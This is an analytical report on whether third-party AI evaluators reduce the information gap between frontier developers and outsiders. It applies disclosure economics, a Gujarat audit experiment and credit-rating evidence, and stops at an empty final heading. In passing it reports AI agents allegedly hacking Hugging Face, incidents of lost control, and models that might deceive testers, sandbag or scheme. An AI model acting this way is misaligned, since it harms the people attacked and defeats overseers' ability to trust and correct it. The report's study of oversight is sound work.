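# Whether third-party evaluators reduce the information gap between AI developers and outsiders

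## What outsiders cannot see, and why institutions might help

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build and run the most capable AI models. These developers know far more than governments, rival companies, customers, researchers and the public about what their newest models can do, how they trained them, and how they decide that a model is safe enough to use. A third-party evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its practices. Some evaluators are private groups, and governments began to set up their own in 2023. Their work matters to anyone who would otherwise have to rely on developers' own claims.

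In the autumn of 2026, an outsider who wanted to know whether a developer's unreleased models were already speeding up its own research could test the models on sale and plot their scores over time, but this might well give the wrong answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out that reading. Anthropic had finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and nobody outside the company could test them.

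The nonprofit evaluator METR needed an invitation to assess how much AI research had accelerated at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders got the conclusion with only part of the evidence for it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that people outside the companies struggle to tell how fast the research is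 going because most of it happens inside them.

### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

Economists say there is an information asymmetry when one party to a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not. The hidden information can be a fact, as when a seller knows that a car's gearbox is failing, or conduct, as when a driver grows careless once the insurer bears the loss. In AI, the facts hidden from outsiders are mostly about what a model can do and how it behaves. The hidden conduct is whether the developer keeps its commitments to run tests, report accidents, and hold a model back when its own rules require it.

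A good test can settle a fact, at least until the model changes, but a developer's conduct continues after the test ends, so somebody has to keep watching or keep coming back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have had this in mind in September 2026, when he committed the company to embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer for a sustained period. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei gave them the job of verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and of reporting incidents.

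Developers usually keep the following to themselves:

- Models that they have trained but not released, including any that only their own staff use.
- Training data, training methods, model architecture and the amount of computing power behind a model. Even the six METR staff who work inside Anthropic do not see the architecture by default, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports, because the company fears leaks through evaluators who may also work for its competitors.
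- Internal use: which teams rely on the models, for what work, and how much faster it makes them.
- Incident records. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general alleged that the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked, was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is a plaintiff's figure, but an outsider has no log against which to check it.
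- Safety decisions, and the arguments among staff that led to them. None of the assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November can read its internal Slack messages, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that malicious actors could use some of the information, and that some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Demanding more publication can therefore only partly close the information gap, and outsiders would still have trouble interpreting what is published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and rarely lets a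 reader judge whether the result generalises or whether the company softened or withheld a bad one.

They expect non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or offer them only to chosen customers, so tests of public products would miss them. Developers may also publish less about risks because criminals can read what they publish. As systems grow more complicated, it becomes harder to tell from an output how the system produced it. And a sufficiently capable model might deceive its testers or underperform on purpose. These are forecasts, and several of the authors have a stake in the matter because they work for METR, Apollo Research and other bodies that would do the auditing. But at least the concern about internal models has already come true at Anthropic.

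The developer may also lack the information that outsiders want. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two uses of outside scrutiny, which are verifying a developer's claims and finding problems that the developer missed or preferred not to look for. As a warning about unverified claims, it cites the tobacco industry, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. An evaluator with complete access can learn what the developer knows, but there may still be things neither of them knows. METR describes this problem in its work at Anthropic, where much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain how to put it together.

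### Keohane's argument

This kind of ignorance is harmful even when nobody lies. A careful developer spends money on precautions, a careless one can make the same claims while spending less, and customers cannot tell them apart. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane based a theory of international institutions on a similar problem. He asked why self-interested states, with no world government above them, create bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which have little power to coerce their stronger members.

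Part of the answer comes from the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Owners know whether their cars are defective but buyers do not, so buyers offer less than a good car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and trades that would have benefited both sides never happen. A dealer with a reputation to lose can fix this, because buyers will believe the dealer when they would not believe a stranger.

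Another part came from Ronald Coase. Suppose that soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The laundry could dry indoors for $20,000, and the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law allows the factory to pollute, the laundry can pay it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop, and both are better off. But Coase's result assumes clear legal liability, perfect information and free bargaining. Keohane argued that world politics has none of these, so institutions that supply even a little of them can make agreements possible that would otherwise fail. He considered supplying information their most important function.

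Before making an agreement, a government needs to know how the other side privately judges the situation, what it intends, and whether it will keep to the deal when circumstances turn against it. Governments readily state their formal positions, but those don't provide this information. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) wrote that governments need "to know their partners, not merely know about them". More talk does not solve the problem, because people can talk a great deal and still mislead. Institutions can supply some of the missing information by setting standards against which members measure one another's conduct, by monitoring that conduct, and by maintaining secretariats that give all members much the same unbiased information.

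Mistrust alone can prevent a deal, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose that two developers would each gain 3 units from slowing down together, and that either would lose 6 by slowing down while the other raced ahead. With no deal, both get 0. If a developer thinks its rival will comply with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) from signing, which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. Suppose both sincerely intend to comply, but each puts the probability that the other will comply at one half. Each then expects −1.5 and refuses. If an evaluator gave both good reason to raise that estimate to 0.9, each would expect 2.1 and sign. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is much cruder than anything in Keohane, partly because it omits the temptation to cheat. It still shows that the developers have to believe the evaluator, and that an honest evaluator who found cheating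 would rightly cause the deal to fail.

Keohane argued that closed governments have more trouble convincing partners of their good faith than open and apparently disorganised ones. If this also holds for AI companies, as seems plausible, a secretive developer that really is careful gets little credit for it, so it has a selfish reason to let evaluators in. Realist critics such as John Mearsheimer, to whom Keohane and Martin (1995) replied, doubted that institutions do much to change what states do. Keohane himself thought institutions could help only when the parties had some interests in common.

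Applied to AI, the argument contains two claims that need separate tests: that the institution produces reliable information, and that this information changes behaviour. METR could measure the pace of research at Anthropic perfectly, and every developer might still carry on as before. It is worse if people act on information that is wrong. Anderljung and colleagues cite Enron, whose external auditors failed to uncover and report a continuing fraud, and warn that bad scrutiny of AI could create a similar false sense of security.

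There is already some evidence for a modest version of the claim about behaviour. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. In these cases developers fixed their own products with a tester's help, which is far from rivals or states trusting each other enough to hold back.

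The analogy with Keohane's institutions also has a weakness. A secretariat serves all the members of its organisation, whereas most private AI evaluators work at the invitation of the company they examine. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

### Who the evaluators are

The *November 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) sets out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems at each company, whereas earlier work tended to assess one model at a time. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay at OpenAI in which six Apollo staff will look for scheming in training, tests and internal use.

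Transluce is a research group that also makes software for analysing what AI agents do. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation by models. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, does evaluations for Anthropic.

Two of the main bodies belong to governments. The UK AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, exists to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models before release. Unlike the other bodies, AVERI, where Miles Brundage works, doesn't perform audits but works on standards for them.

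### Four kinds of evaluation

People use "evaluation" for at least four different jobs, and whoever commissions one should decide early which of them they want.

The most familiar form of third-party evaluation is testing a model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the usual methods: automated question sets, tasks in which a model must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden "flag", probing by subject experts, and studies that compare what people can do with and without the model's help. Light automated testing takes a week or two, and the most intensive testing takes several weeks. The institute declined to treat a good result as a certificate of safety. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and users may later find better prompts or attach new tools. These tests also reveal little about the developer's conduct.

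Outsiders can review a developer's written argument, such as Anthropic's risk reports, which periodically assess the dangers of its models, including those it uses only internally. The reviewer asks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, ideally after seeing evidence left out of the public version. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its August report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Judging Anthropic's hidden conduct here requires hidden facts, since nobody can say whether it applied its threshold properly without knowing how much its models were speeding up research. A review can also lead to changes in the developer's document. After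 reviewing the same section of the February report, METR (2026) issued an updated version of its review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text.

An audit is wider in scope and examines a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover the whole organisation, because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer and because security and internal decision-making matter as much as test scores. They propose four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI responded to critics of its embedded assessments by saying that no standards for such work exist yet. Without a stated standard,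 an embedded evaluator with a desk and a company laptop may still not be carrying out an audit in the strict sense.

An incident investigation starts with a known event and works back to its causes. Investigators need logs, monitoring records and people who will talk, and can learn both what the agents did and what the company noticed and when. METR has investigated the 2026 hacking incidents separately from its work on the pace of research, and Transluce also runs incident investigations. Investigators can only examine events that somebody has noticed and told them about, so even after a very good investigation of one break-in, an outsider still doesn't know whether there were 80.

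## When a developer's own statements can be believed

Most of what outsiders know about an advanced AI model comes from the company that built it. This need not be a problem, according to an economic argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made separately in 1981. They showed that a seller who knows the quality of a product will usually reveal it, even if the quality is mediocre and no law requires disclosure. They assumed that buyers can check what the seller says, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers know the seller has the information.

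### Why silence should look bad

Imagine five developers whose models have safety scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Each knows its own score and wants outsiders to think well of it. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but outsiders would check and catch a false score. They assume every silent developer has the average score of the silent ones.

If all five developers start out silent, outsiders assume each scores 50, the average. The developers at 75 and 100 do better by publishing, so they do. The remaining three average 25, so the developer at 50 now gains by publishing too. The last two average 12.5, so the developer at 25 also publishes. Only the worst developer is still silent, and outsiders can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

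Now suppose that publishing a score also reveals trade secrets, and that a developer values this loss at 20 points. The developers at 75 and 100 still publish. The one at 50 then publishes too, because it keeps 30 points and would get only 25 by staying silent. The developer at 25 would keep only 5 by publishing, so it stays silent and gets 12.5. If the loss is 40 points instead, the process stops after the developer at 100 publishes and keeps 60. The developer at 75 stays silent because it gets 37.5 that way and would keep only 35 by publishing.

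| True score | Left after publishing, if secrets cost 20 | Choice | Left after publishing, if secrets cost 40 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | silent | −40 | silent |
| 25 | 5 | silent | −15 | silent |
| 50 | 30 | publishes | 10 | silent |
| 75 | 55 | publishes | 35 | silent |
| 100 | 80 | publishes | 60 | publishes |
| Credit for silence | 12.5 | | 37.5 | |

If disclosure costs 40, outsiders give the same 37.5 to a developer that deserves 75 and to one that deserves 0. Both can truthfully plead commercial secrecy, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the plea about which of them is safe. Robert Verrecchia worked out a general version of this in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). When disclosure is costly, investors can't tell whether a quiet firm has bad news or news that isn't good enough to justify the cost.

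The outcome also depends on what outsiders believe at the start. If they assumed that every silent developer scored zero, the developer at 25 would give up the 20 points and publish, because the remaining 5 is better than zero. So in this example, developers disclose more when outsiders are sceptical.

An evaluator that outsiders trust could reduce what developers lose by disclosing. If the evaluator sees the secrets but publishes only the score, that loss might fall from 40 points to 5, and then every developer except the one at 0 would go back to publishing.

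Unravelling can also fail because outsiders may not know whether the developer has the information. If a developer publishes no result on whether its model could help with a cyberattack, outsiders can't tell whether it concealed the result or never ran the test. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when investors are unsure whether managers know anything, managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no news. This gives developers a reason not to look for problems, as Anderljung and colleagues warn.

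### Readers who trust silence too much

Even where disclosure is free and lying is impossible, readers may not be as sceptical as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a two-player laboratory game. The sender received a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the receiver or withhold it, but could not misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, much as a developer gains when outsiders overrate its safety.

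Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a sender showed nothing. If unravelling had worked, every sender with a 2 or more would have shown it, and receivers would have responded to silence by guessing 1. Senders seem to have anticipated the high guesses and withheld numbers because of them. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average their expectations were accurate.

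Lenient guesses give senders a reason to stay silent. In a hypothetical example, senders withhold every 1 and every 2, so a silent sender holds 1.5 on average. If receivers guess 2.5, they overrate a sender with a 2 by half a point and a sender with a 1 by one and a half points, so neither has a reason to disclose. If receivers guessed 1 instead, the sender with a 2 would do better by disclosing.

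Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to people who don't get repeated feedback. This limit matters a great deal in ordinary markets, where buyers who keep getting bad products from sellers who disclose nothing can learn from it. It matters less in AI, because nobody routinely tells the public afterwards what a withheld test result was. But regulators and large corporate customers have more experience and more at stake than laboratory subjects, so it's unclear how much of the subjects' leniency they would share.

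### Talk, signals and selected results

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and that nobody can check. Such talk can still be informative. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can believe each other about who will pull over, since neither gains from a collision. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk conveys less as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. A company's assurance that it takes safety seriously conveys very little, because a careless company would give it too.

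A costly signal is an action that a worse speaker would find too expensive to copy. Suppose a developer promises to pay 10 units if its model causes an accident of a specified kind, and that being believed is worth 2 units to it. A careful developer with a 5% chance of such an accident expects to pay 0.5 and makes the promise. A careless one with a 50% chance expects to pay 5 and doesn't. The promise is informative because its expected cost is higher for the careless developer. An expensive safety conference wouldn't show that a company is careful, since a careless rival with the same budget could hold one too. Legal penalties for false statements work the same way as the promise, as does inviting an evaluator who is free to publish bad news. If the developer can edit the findings, though, a careless company has much less to fear from the invitation, so it is weaker evidence of care.

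Developers can also mislead outsiders with genuine results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. In the most extreme case, the researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models.

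Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, and luck in the voting moves each variant's rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring variant will be rated about 20 points above its true level. A developer that publishes only this score exaggerates the model's performance, even though the test was real. In practice the variants will differ in quality, so choosing the best one also brings some real improvement, but a reader can't separate the improvement from the luck without knowing how many variants there were and how they scored. The operators of the ranking rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that each developer may choose how many variants to submit. That may answer a rival developer's complaint, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the published score.

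A developer running a safety test might try several ways of prompting the model and report the one that produced the fewest dangerous answers, or repeat a disappointing test until the result improved. The number of attempts is therefore often as informative as the result.

A developer's claim can also be less credible if the developer knows in advance how others will check it. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which designed cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. The standard was public and the test results were real, but regulators could learn little from those results about the cars on the road. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that evaluators need a "searching attitude" as well as fixed tests, because a developer can prepare for those.

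### How much developers disclose now

The broadest measure of disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, from the size of the training data to protection for whistleblowers. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models.) Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies averaged 40.69 points. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. A middle group of seven, which included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. Companies earned points for disclosure, not good conduct, so a company could earn a point by clearly describing an alarming risk.

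The average had been 58 in 2024, but the 17-point drop is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 items were unchanged. Fifty-five were new and 36 were revised. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, mentions the changed criteria alongside the fall, and reports that Meta went from 60 points to 31. Cases in which a company stopped publishing something are better evidence of a retreat. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Fourteen prepared their own reports for the 2024 edition, but only seven did so for 2025, and Wan's team had to compile reports for six others, including Anthropic.

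What companies disclosed about their tests looks a good deal like the laboratory game:

| Information about tests and safeguards | Companies that disclosed it (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published when the model came out | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside parties under contract to evaluate risks | 5 |
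| Measured effect of safeguards | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

A high capability score helps to sell the product, but Wan and colleagues point out that publishing a risk may expose the company to lawsuits from people the model harms. The zero in the last row weakens even the favourable results, since a model trained on the test questions may be recalling the answers. An outsider can't tell how much of a score is due to recall if nobody reports how much the training data overlaps with the test.

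Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the Index team's item-by-item scoring of Anthropic, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, shows how a card can address a topic and still leave out most of what a reader would need. The card for Claude 4 listed the broad kinds of training data, such as public web pages, data from contractors, and data from users who had opted in. That earned Anthropic a point for naming how it acquired data, but the company did not identify its main datasets or say how much data it used. On data processing, the card mentioned several methods "including deduplication and classification". The scorers refused the point because the word "including" left open what else Anthropic had done.

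Four other companies, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as their size, their architecture and the earlier models they were derived from. Wan and colleagues conclude that current model cards and technical reports generally leave out this information.

Risk reports go further than test scores, but they also leave out evidence. METR saw some of that omitted evidence privately when it reviewed Anthropic's August report. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list evidence that would help outsiders judge how far AI has taken over AI research. It includes how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power, which actions it permits its AI systems to take, and how often those systems have subverted human control. They found that the existing data came mainly from capability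 benchmarks, with little on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams or how often its errors get past human reviewers.

Some newer evidence suggests that developers have remained secretive about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. None came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This test is narrower than the Index's, and a company could disclose something about its data and still fail it. But one would expect developers who give their models away to be relatively forthcoming. Outsiders can use published weights to test a model, but not to check claims about how the developer made it.

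Developers sometimes leave out information that is neither bad news nor a valuable secret. After Wan and colleagues sent the companies their initial scores, the companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 items each, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points. Some information was already public but hard to find. For the six companies that had not submitted reports, an AI search agent found relevant material that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 items per company, although experts had to remove irrelevant results. A buyer or regulator should therefore ask the developer about a gap before drawing strong conclusions from it, because refusing to answer a specific question is better evidence that the developer has something to hide than an omission is.

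### Why developers keep secrets

Developers usually cite competition to justify withholding information. For 11 of the first 18 items in its report, all concerning data, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and withheld to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. It added that naming the sources of licensed data would not necessarily make development more responsible. It has a point, since outsiders would learn little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon from a list of newspapers that licensed their archives.

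Computing power is probably a more valuable secret. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their investment in it as an important advantage over rivals, and the models that outsiders believe took the most computing power to train are also those whose developers reveal the least about it. This fits the example of the five developers, in which good developers stay silent as well as bad ones when they have more to lose by disclosing. But some companies disclose a lot despite the same competitive pressures. IBM earned all 34 points for data, computing power and other resources, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues infer that company choice plays a large part in how much is disclosed. That seems right, but IBM's secrets may be worth less to a rival than those of a company with one of the strongest models, so its openness doesn't prove that OpenAI could disclose as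 much without serious harm to its business.

Lawsuits are another reason for secrecy. Several developers face copyright claims over their training data, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A company's lawyers will naturally advise it to say as little as possible about where its data came from. This secrecy protects the company and not the public, so outsiders need not respect it as much as secrecy kept for security reasons.

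Security concerns are more serious, because an exact description of a company's defences could help someone steal its models. Yet eight of the 13 companies described their measures against theft in enough detail to earn a point, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other things. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security. If so, security can justify withholding the details of a defence, but it is a weak reason for refusing to say what kind of defence it is.

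Disclosure can also help others go faster. Anderljung and colleagues note that knowledge of a model's training methods, size or capabilities makes it easier for malicious actors to create a similar one. Competitors can use the same knowledge. If a developer announces that a particular technique has doubled the pace of its research, its rivals learn which technique to try. This concern is particularly serious for anyone worried about a race between developers, since some of the details that would let outsiders judge the pace of a developer's research would also let competitors speed up their own.

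Chan and colleagues accept that commercial sensitivity and staff privacy may justify giving some measurements only to auditors or government officials. They also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect each company's secrets and show the general trend, but they could hide which company's models had repeatedly evaded control. A rival deciding whether to slow down, or a customer choosing a supplier, would need to know that.

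Outsiders still can't tell from this whether a particular refusal to disclose is justified. A developer with bad results can exaggerate how much disclosure would harm it, and "proprietary" could describe almost any item. The Index has a modest remedy for one case. Its scorers would have given Anthropic a point for its payments for licensed data if the company had said that its contracts prevented it from revealing them. That answer would have been more useful than "proprietary" because the other party to the contract could contradict it.

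### Three questions to ask of a statement

A reader who has only the developer's statement to go on can ask who, if anyone, could show it to be false, and how much that would harm the developer. Anthropic's account of its web crawler is fairly credible by these criteria. The company says the crawler identifies itself as ClaudeBot and obeys robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Any owner with server logs could catch ClaudeBot disobeying and publish the evidence, which would do some harm to Anthropic's reputation. Owners would have more trouble catching a crawler that hid its name.

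Outsiders learn much less from a claim to have used methods "including deduplication and classification", because a single use of each would make it true. A benchmark score is somewhere in between. Outsiders may be able to repeat the test if they have the code and prompts, but they still need to ask how many versions the developer tried.

The expected penalty for lying depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on the size of the penalty. If a company would lose 100 units when a lie was discovered, but the chance of discovery is only 1%, its expected loss is 1 unit, and a modest commercial gain would outweigh that. Anthropic's statement that it trained Claude 4 on the data of users who had opted in is specific and could be false, but users can't see the training data, so they would have difficulty finding out. The same is true of a developer's claims about how much its unreleased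 models speed up its own research. Its staff or an evaluator with access to internal records could contradict them, but customers, rivals and most governments could not.

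## Who chooses and pays the evaluator, and whether a developer may refuse

An evaluator with access to internal records could contradict a developer's claims, but it has reasons not to if the developer chose it, pays it and can decline to invite it back. Auditors in other industries have the same problem. The best evidence comes from India, where four economists worked with a pollution regulator to change how auditors got their work and measured whether this made them more honest.

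### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The rules were strict on paper. A factory that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

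The system still produced bad information, and everyone involved knew it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, which for most of them was less than the cost of taking the readings and analysing them in a laboratory. Auditors presumably skipped some readings and filled in the numbers some other way. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

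The experiment covered 473 factories, of which 233 came under a new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 233 an auditor, whom the factory had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency made surprise visits to repeat some of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew there was a 20% chance of such a back-check, but not when it would come. In the second year, their pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

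The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers also had a random sample of these factories back-checked, so they could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were only just below it, where they would probably attract less suspicion than a very low reading. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and these same auditors made fewer false reports under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than better auditors.

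Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop at the dirtiest sites. The board kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have achieved much less. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries.

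### How AI evaluation compares

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* notes that the AI companies choose who examines them. Under the terms Transluce published for its pilot, OpenAI must also approve each member of the team that works on its premises, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for refusing someone, but the company applying them is the one being examined. OpenAI had already set the terms of reference in September, when it published four areas and seven principles for assessors to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

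No central pool pays AI evaluators. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by CNBC (2026) that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

Back-checks should be easier in AI than in Gujarat because a developer can store an exact copy of a model for a second team to run the same test on months later, whereas a factory's pollution changes between visits. The second team would need the same access and enough detail about the first team's methods. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is partly a back-check on the developer, since Transluce's staff will examine how good OpenAI's own tests are. To back-check Transluce, somebody would have to repeat a random part of its work without telling it which part.

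Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder to copy. The Gujarat researchers could compare an auditor's reading with another taken two weeks later, but there may never be a test that shows whether METR was right to agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low. Whoever commissions an evaluation could still reward accuracy on narrower questions. For example, an evaluator could predict the highest score that a better-funded team will later get from the same model, and earn more if the prediction is right.

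Gujarat also had a regulator that could shut a factory down. Duflo and colleagues presume that factories cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive reliable reports. An AI evaluator whose report goes to the developer and the newspapers has much less enforcement power behind it. But some AI evaluators refuse all money from developers, which would have been unusual among Gujarat's auditors.

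### How a certifier can profit by revealing little

An evaluator can be honest and still tell outsiders very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a certifier that can find out how good a seller's product is and decides how much to tell buyers. He showed that, under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether the product meets some minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

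The five developers from the earlier example, with safety scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, show how this can happen. Suppose customers pay a price equal to a model's expected score, and assume that a developer without a certificate scores 0. A monopoly certifier charges 49 for a certificate and gives one to every developer that pays. If all five have certificates, customers expect each to score 50, the average. A developer that pays keeps 1 and one that refuses gets 0, so all five pay. The certifier collects 245, and customers learn nothing. If it published exact scores and charged everyone the same fee, it could collect at most 150, because no developer would pay more than its own score. If some models did more harm than good, the certifier would have to turn those away, which leads to the pass-or-fail standard in Lizzeri's result.

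This describes a certifier that maximises profit, so it fits a consulting firm better than a nonprofit. But developers might prefer a lenient certificate whatever the evaluator's motives, and an evaluator that insists on publishing exact results may get fewer invitations.

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In Gujarat, competition seems to have had the opposite effect, since auditors undercut one another until the fee no longer covered the cost of the measurements. The results probably differ because Lizzeri's certifiers follow the disclosure rules they announce and buyers know those rules, whereas the pollution board couldn't easily tell a careful audit from an invented one. More AI evaluators will therefore help outsiders only if outsiders can tell which ones do good work.

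Credit rating is the best-known market in which the party being rated pays. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds in those years. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those expected to bring in higher fees.

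Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies of ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team whose ratings the agency published, and that the size of the disagreement between the teams predicted later downgrades.

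In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge up front, which makes an agency's fee depend less on giving the rating the client wants. But in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Outsiders may learn more when the developer pays for the evaluation. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers pay for certification, buyers can learn something from a missing certificate, because the seller apparently wanted to hide poor quality. When buyers have to pay, they learn nothing about the product from a missing certificate. If a charity or government funds AI evaluations, a developer without one can plausibly blame the evaluator's budget or waiting list, but a rich company that could buy its own evaluation can't. This reasoning holds only if the evaluator would have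 been honest, so it supports making developers bear the cost but not letting them choose the evaluator. The Gujarat system stopped factories from paying their auditors directly, and AI evaluation could use the same arrangement, funded by a levy on developers.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

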